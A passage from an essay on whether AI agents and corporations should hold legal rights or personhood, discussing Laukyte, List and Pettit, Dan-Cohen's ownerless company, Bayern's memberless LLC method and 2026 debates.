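Smith doubts that being someone's creator should matter so much. She describes an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a woman has her mind copied into a device so that the copy can run her household. The copy wakes up terrified and without a body, and learns that it exists only for the woman's benefit. It seems barbaric to deny the copy rights for that reason, which gives Laukyte some support against a strict human-benefit criterion. But Smith acknowledges that the copy appears to feel panic, so the case may show only that feelings matter, and Laukyte's argument does not rely on feelings.

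Laukyte says her question and the question about human benefit may well lead to the same answer. To see whether hers is a usable test, one needs a case where the answers might differ. Suppose lawmakers consider letting purchasing agents keep a share of the money they save and spend it on computing power for themselves. The market among the agents becomes larger and more stable, but hospitals pay slightly more overall and no human being gains. List and Pettit would refuse the right. Laukyte would ask whether we would like to live in that environment. If "we" means human beings, they would presumably prefer the cheaper supplies, and the answer is again no. If "we" includes the purchasing agents, one has already decided that their interests count, which was the matter in dispute.

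So we cannot use the inter-relational viewpoint to decide what to do when the two criteria conflict. It is more useful as a reminder to look at long-term and indirect effects, such as whether suppliers could still trust the contracts they sign. But someone who applies the human-benefit criterion can consider those effects too.

In connecting her viewpoint with environmental ethics, Laukyte seems to combine two different ideas. She writes that we can improve our own lot through the environment we create, which still appeals to human benefit, though indirectly. But she also invokes the philosopher Arne Naess's Deep Ecology, which holds that nature is valuable whether or not it is useful to humans or animals. That view would give her a real alternative to List and Pettit, but she does not explain, as she would need to, why a society that includes purchasing agents has the kind of value that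 Naess finds in nature.

Others have developed the environmental comparison in more detail. Gellers, in *Rights for Robots*, draws on animal rights and the rights of nature to work out which kinds of personhood a nonhuman entity might qualify for. *Can AI Agents have Rights* (2026) separates rights from moral personhood, sentience and consciousness, much as Laukyte does, and considers how AI agents with rights might benefit society. The agents might help solve problems that require a lot of coordination, for example, or their rights might counter the concentration of corporate power. These reasons are more concrete than an appeal to a thriving environment, and List and Pettit could accept them because people would benefit.

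### List's two kinds of rights

List addresses the question of rights by separating legal from moral personhood. A moral person matters for its own sake, whereas a legal person need not.

List also distinguishes rights by what justifies them. A non-derivative right, such as a human right, rests on the intrinsic moral significance of its holder. A derivative right is justified more indirectly, usually by the goods it promotes. For example, a university can own buildings and employ staff because it could not otherwise do the teaching and research that people want from it. List proposes that AI systems could have derivative rights and legal personhood, but only if this served the interests of those who matter intrinsically. He means mainly human beings, but perhaps also other living creatures, so his criterion is somewhat broader than the one Laukyte calls anthropocentric. In 2021 he suspected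 that AI systems did not yet meet this criterion, but thought they might as they became more autonomous and capable.

The purchasing agent's right to contract could easily be derivative. Lawmakers would have a reason to grant it if hospitals got supplies more cheaply and reliably when programs could contract in their own names. If the arrangement mostly left suppliers unpaid, lawmakers could withdraw the right without wronging the program.

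List and Laukyte both think that a responsible artificial agent could have legal rights without being conscious, but they disagree about why it should have them. Laukyte thinks it is inconsistent to refuse rights to an artificial agent that meets the same conditions as a group. List sees no inconsistency if the right would do no good. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he had already argued, with qualifications, that treating groups as responsible does not commit us to giving them rights of their own. Laukyte comes close to this position when she says that capacities alone do not justify a right. But once she accepts that other reasons are needed, a lawmaker can treat companies and programs differently because those reasons differ.

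List argues that only entities with phenomenal consciousness, or at least the potential for it, can have non-derivative rights, though consciousness may not be sufficient. An entity is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experiences. He argues that if moral status depended on the capacities of an agent, an AI system with capacities like ours would have a moral status like ours. He wants to avoid that result without reserving moral status for the human species, which would be arbitrary and would exclude great apes. Requiring consciousness lets him include all human beings and many animals while excluding companies and the AI systems of 2021.

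He excluded those systems on empirical grounds. He relied on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness requires massive internal feedback of the kind found in the mammalian cortex. He thought conventional computers lacked this feedback, but allowed that computers built more like brains might have it. If the theory is wrong, the exclusion loses its main support, though the condition could still be right.

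Smith objects to the condition, asking why only conscious beings should have non-derivative rights if a group can be a person, with responsibilities of its own, without being conscious. An interest in keeping one's property, for instance, does not obviously depend on feeling anything. List can reply that responsibility concerns what an agent can do, while moral significance concerns whether anything matters to it. The distinction is plausible, but he needs to argue for it, and the fact that consciousness sorts humans, animals, companies and computers the way he wanted is weak support.

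### Interests, and whether the agent matters for its own sake

One could also base rights on interests. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, disputed some of List and Pettit's claims about the value of giving groups legal rights. According to Laukyte and Smith, Briggs proposed that a person is a creature for which things can go well or badly. Giving rights to a rock is pointless because a rock cannot benefit from them.

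In a footnote, Laukyte replies that the proposal resembles her own, since being able to benefit is itself a capacity. But it is a different sort of capacity from those in her four conditions. Even a newborn baby, who cannot be party to a contract, can benefit from many things. In the same footnote, she also calls the proposal too restrictive because it could deny rights to the natural environment, which may have no interests. But her four conditions also exclude the environment, since a forest is not a rational and responsible agent. If forests should have rights, the reason must be something other than agency, and the comparison with corporations does not provide one.

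Smith observes that one can judge objectively whether things are going well for *The Economist* by whether the causes it supports, such as penal reform, are succeeding. By that standard, the purchasing agent would have interests, because things go well for it when it finds cheap gloves. But things also go well for a thermostat when the room reaches 25 °C, so success in reaching a goal seems too weak a basis for rights. If an interest requires some experience of things going well or badly, the proposal again depends on List's condition of consciousness. Briggs thought it not so obvious that a group could never feel pain. One could say the same of a program, but the claim that a program can feel pain would need separate evidence.

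People can also have duties to an organization that has no welfare of its own. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, argue that we can owe it to an organization to keep a promise, although it has no right to life. They explain this by individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action. A supplier who breaks a promise to a charity lets down the people who act through it. The purchasing agent has no members whose interests could ground such a duty. The hospital's staff and patients might suffer if the gloves never came, but the supplier would then have wronged them, not necessarily the program.

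Laukyte ends her article by asking about the health and emotions of artificial agents, and what a full life would be for one. These are questions about moral patients, beings that matter for their own sake. Meeting her four conditions can support an artificial agent's legal standing and responsibility, but it does not show that the agent is a moral patient. The purchasing agent could understand its contracts, keep them and answer for breaking them even if nothing that happened to it was good or bad for it.

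## Her later proposal to see AI and corporations as machines

Laukyte stopped using the word "person" for artificial agents in *The intelligent machine* (2021), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. She argued that the law had made a mistake by not keeping legal persons clearly separate from human persons. Corporations were able to claim rights that belong to human beings because the law called them persons too. To avoid repeating the mistake with AI, she proposed to stop using the fiction of the person for things that are not persons in the original sense of the word, and to see both corporations and AI as intelligent machines.

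### How corporations came to claim human rights

The corporate form goes back to ancient Rome, but corporations gained their extensive rights mainly under Anglo-American law. In her 2017 article, Laukyte began her account with *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which she said the US Supreme Court recognized that corporations could sue and be sued. According to Pollman's *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* (2011), however, the Court treated the college's charter as a contract and gave it the same constitutional protection as any other contract.

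Early British and American corporations could operate only within their own country and could not control other corporations. These restrictions loosened over time. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that closely held companies, which have few owners, could assert religious convictions as individuals can.

Laukyte gives two explanations of that decision. One is that the Court gave the company the right indirectly, through the people who own it. The other is the metaphor of the company as a person. If the company and its owners are both persons, nothing seems to prevent them from having the same right, and a corporation could in theory claim any human right.

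If the right depends on the owners' convictions, a program without owners cannot claim it, whatever the law calls the program. AI is likely to gain rights as corporations did only if courts extend rights because of the word "person" itself. American case law suggests that they do so only to a limited extent. As Pollman points out, corporations are protected against double jeopardy (a second trial for the same offence), but the Supreme Court denies them the privilege against self-incrimination, which it considers purely personal. In 2011 the Court also held that an exemption for "personal privacy" in the Freedom of Information Act does not cover corporations.

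### Two companies without people

Laukyte took the metaphor from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, whose book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* first appeared in 1986. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, retells Dan-Cohen's story of Rupert Personless, who founds a company with several partners to make widgets. The company goes public, the founders retire, and professional managers take over. It then buys back all its shares, so nobody owns it, and it dismisses its employees and hands management over to computers.

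Dan-Cohen argues that this would hardly change the company's legal position. It could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and would still have to perform its contracts. Later the company gets into financial trouble, so the computers sell shares to outsiders, who bring back human managers. Dan-Cohen wants lawyers to look at what an organization is like instead of assuming that it resembles an individual.

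In 1986 this was only a thought experiment. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has since described how to set up something similar under existing American law. Laukyte cites his essay *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016). Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, as the law calls an LLC's owners.
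2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the necessary hardware and intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The software can then make contracts, own property and sue through the company, and no human has to approve its decisions. The software does not have to be very intelligent. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing. However, the company would need a way to hire a lawyer, or it could lose lawsuits by default.

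The last step is controversial. Under a uniform act on LLCs, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, and the lawyer Matt Scherer argues that courts would not let a memberless company continue. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can solve this problem, but he also offers a workaround in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. He argues that one permissive state would be enough, because other states generally defer to the law of the state where a company was organized.

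In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues discuss variants for English, German and Swiss law. Laukyte also reports Burri's argument that if one EU member state recognized an AI-run company, all the others would have to do the same.

A software purchasing agent could therefore buy surgical gloves through its own company without meeting any of Laukyte's four conditions. The founder would only have to draft the right documents. This makes her 2017 argument less important in practice, since software could acquire many of these rights before anyone had decided whether it deserved them.

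Laukyte compares the rights of the two companies in a footnote. She says Bayern's company can exercise rights under both private law, which governs matters such as contracts and property, and public law, which governs relations with the state. Dan-Cohen's company, which she calls Personless, Inc., can exercise rights only under private law, and only if those rights are directly or indirectly connected with its goals.

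That contrast does not quite fit what Bayern and Dan-Cohen describe. Bayern's 2016 essay is about private-law rights, and in 2019 he says constitutional rights have nothing to do with his argument. According to Reyes, Dan-Cohen's company supports political candidates before and after it becomes automated. Laukyte may mean that Bayern's company, as an ordinary LLC, would also receive whatever public-law rights courts give to companies, while a company treated as a machine would not. If so, she has identified a disadvantage of bringing AI into the legal system through existing company law.

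The connection with the company's goals is a weak limit. A donation to a politician who promises lower taxes on widgets serves a widget company's goals, so the restriction to private law would have to prevent the company from claiming a right to make it.

Laukyte finds a reason for limiting corporate rights in Dan-Cohen's distinction between two conceptions of law, one in which it protects individual autonomy and another in which it promotes social welfare. Dan-Cohen argues that corporate rights can be justified only on the social welfare conception. Contract rights for Personless, Inc. could be good for trade, but no one's religious freedom would suffer if the company had none. Dan-Cohen does allow corporations some claims on grounds similar to those for human rights, an issue Laukyte mentions but leaves aside.

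### What changed between the two papers

Laukyte was still comparing people, corporations and AI in terms of personhood in 2018, when she gave a talk in Jerusalem called *Stairway to personhood*. By 2021 she had changed her position on several points:

| | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Category for a qualifying AI | Person, in the performative sense | Intelligent machine |
| Basis for tailoring its rights | Its capacities | Its abilities and the purposes it serves |
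| Growth of corporate rights | A path that AI might also follow | A mistake to avoid repeating |
| Place of AI in society | A participant in a shared social environment | More a means than an end |

The third change is smaller than it looks, because even in 2017 Laukyte did not treat that history as a justification. In 2021 she concluded that some of the reasons behind it were unsound, because they depended on confusing two kinds of person. She still put corporations and artificial agents in the same category, but she now took this as a reason to give corporations fewer rights, rather than to give artificial agents more, as she had in 2017.

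The new name also changes little by itself, because an intelligent machine that can make a contract is still a legal person in the usual sense. Laukyte could give the purchasing agent every right she would have given it in 2017 without calling it a person.

A footnote on how to tailor rights contains a more important change. Laukyte writes that rights can be tailored to what the holder is able to do, which was her approach in 2017, or to the purposes the holder should serve. The two approaches seem to conflict until people agree on what kind of thing a robot is. By 2021, she saw robots as "more means than ends in themselves".

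Suppose a program could manage property competently, but no person or institution had any use for this. On Laukyte's 2017 view, the program's competence would have counted in favour of a right to own property, although she also required other reasons. If the program is mainly a means, its competence matters only once someone has a purpose for it. This view brings her close to List and Pettit's human-benefit criterion, which she had tried to replace with the inter-relational viewpoint.

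Her 2021 proposal therefore goes beyond narrowing her claim about the word "person" and partly reverses her account of why an artificial agent should have rights. The reversal is provisional, since she says the future evolution of robots may lead her to revise her view of them as means, and she calls the argument a work in progress.

Laukyte also warns that AI may develop as corporations did if people use it only for profit, and suggests that it might develop better with social purposes built in. If an AI system's rights depend on its purposes, the company that designs it can influence those rights by choosing the purposes.

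### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In the meantime, the European Parliament had suggested, in a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil-law rules for robotics, considering a specific legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter against the idea because they considered legal personality for robots inappropriate under any legal model.

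The Parliament later changed its position. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports that in a 2020 resolution the Parliament saw no need to give legal personality to emerging digital technologies. One objection to electronic personhood was that whoever is liable for damage needs assets to pay for it, and a robot would have none unless someone provided them.

The Parliament wanted electronic personhood to ensure that someone paid for accidents, and a legal person created for that purpose could in theory have only duties. In her 2017 proposal, Laukyte was asking which rights an agent should have because of what it can do. In 2021, like the signatories, she now opposed robot personhood, but she went further by applying the same reasoning to corporations.

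Her machine metaphor also creates a difficulty about liability. One of her reviewers remarked that you cannot hold a watermill liable for killing a fish. A watermill has an owner who can pay, but Personless, Inc. does not, so the people it injures can recover their losses only if the company itself is liable. A workable category of intelligent machines would therefore have to include machines that can owe money. Laukyte describes a related problem with piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards a company's separate status and holds the people behind it liable. If the company is autonomous, the court might find only algorithms behind it.

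### Whether a new metaphor helps

Mocanu cites Laukyte's metaphor and finds it somewhat unhelpful, because we have no definition of intelligence or consciousness and have limited ability to detect either in others. This would be a serious problem if a court had to measure a system's intelligence before giving it rights. But a registration requirement could settle which systems have legal capacity, much as the formalities of forming an LLC do in Bayern's method. Laukyte could then manage without a definition of intelligence, though it would be less clear why she needed the word "intelligent".

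Pollman had already discussed Dan-Cohen's metaphor in 2011 and identified a more basic limit, which is that calling a corporation a machine does not tell a court which rights to grant it. The metaphor does make the court consider which human interests a corporate right would protect, because it does not invite the court to apply existing laws for people, as calling the corporation a person does. Pollman recommends asking whether giving a corporation a particular right would promote the purpose of that right, which a court can do whatever it calls the corporation.

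That test gives clear answers for the purchasing agent in at least two cases, and neither answer depends on the metaphor. Enforceable contracts make trade more reliable, and they can do so when one party is a program. The privilege against self-incrimination exists partly to protect a person's private life, which the agent presumably lacks.

The law on animals is another reason to doubt that a new category would achieve much by itself. Many European legal systems now state that animals are not things, but according to Mocanu they still treat animals much like goods.

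Mocanu would keep the word "person" and make it more flexible. Her gradient theory builds on the German doctrine of partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) and on the bundle theory of legal personhood, which holds that personhood consists of separate elements and that an entity can have some without the others. A legislature using this approach could let an AI system make contracts without giving it any claim to religious freedom. This would achieve much of what Laukyte wanted from the machine metaphor, but only if courts don't go from recognizing some rights to recognizing all of them, as Laukyte thinks they did with corporations.

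### The debate in 2026

Her warning about corporations has become more topical. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a white paper for the Institute for Family Studies, argues that social and legal developments in the United States point toward some form of personhood for AI. Because law develops by analogy, lawyers could cite the rights of corporations or of intelligent animals to argue for AI personhood. Ehrett associates the older American understanding of rights with beliefs about the created nature of human beings. Laukyte's objection does not require those beliefs, because it is based on the purposes that corporations and machines serve.

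Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about corporate forms for AI. They expect that incentives and selection would eventually make "A-corps" persistent, legally identifiable and coherent in their goals. Such entities would respond rationally to liability. If they are right, this undermines the comparison with a watermill, which doesn't change how it runs when its owner is fined. It might also help identify an agent that someone can copy or replace. But they are predicting an eventual equilibrium, and until then liability would do little to deter an A-corp that had nothing to lose.

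The literary scholar Lisa Siraganian opposes AI personhood altogether. In *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), an essay adapted from her book *The Problem of Personhood*, she contrasts two ways of arguing for nonhuman rights. In 1972 the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for trees and rivers because he wanted to change how people valued the environment. He treated legal personhood as something people construct for their own ends. Recent advocates of AI personhood tend to start from how people already interact with AI and conclude that the law must treat AI accordingly.

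Siraganian thinks Daniel Dennett's intentional stance encourages this mistake. Dennett sometimes treats a computer's intentions as a useful pretence and sometimes says that computers really are intentional systems. Legal theorists can then start by pretending that a computer has intentions and conclude that it is a real agent. Siraganian does not cite Laukyte in the essay, but the criticism applies to Laukyte's 2017 article, which moves from explaining behaviour as if it were rational to rights for artificial agents. It applies much less to Laukyte's 2021 proposal, which starts from the purposes of machines.

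Siraganian mentions that "intelligent machine" has seemed a better term for AI, but she doubts that better terms are enough. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, she argues that our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, so we tend to imagine a human mind whenever we use it. This is a stronger objection to Laukyte's wording than the lack of a definition, because "intelligent" could bring back the comparison with people that "machine" was supposed to prevent. Siraganian's remarks about how stupid today's algorithms are seem less convincing given how well language models now analyse moral dilemmas, but her argument about purposes does not depend on them.

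She quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that one cannot treat something as both a tool and a colleague, and concludes that we have to choose. We may have to if the question is whether to respect AI for its own sake. It is less clear that contract law requires a choice, because people set up companies as tools for making widgets or running hospitals, and they also negotiate with them, sign agreements with them and sue them.
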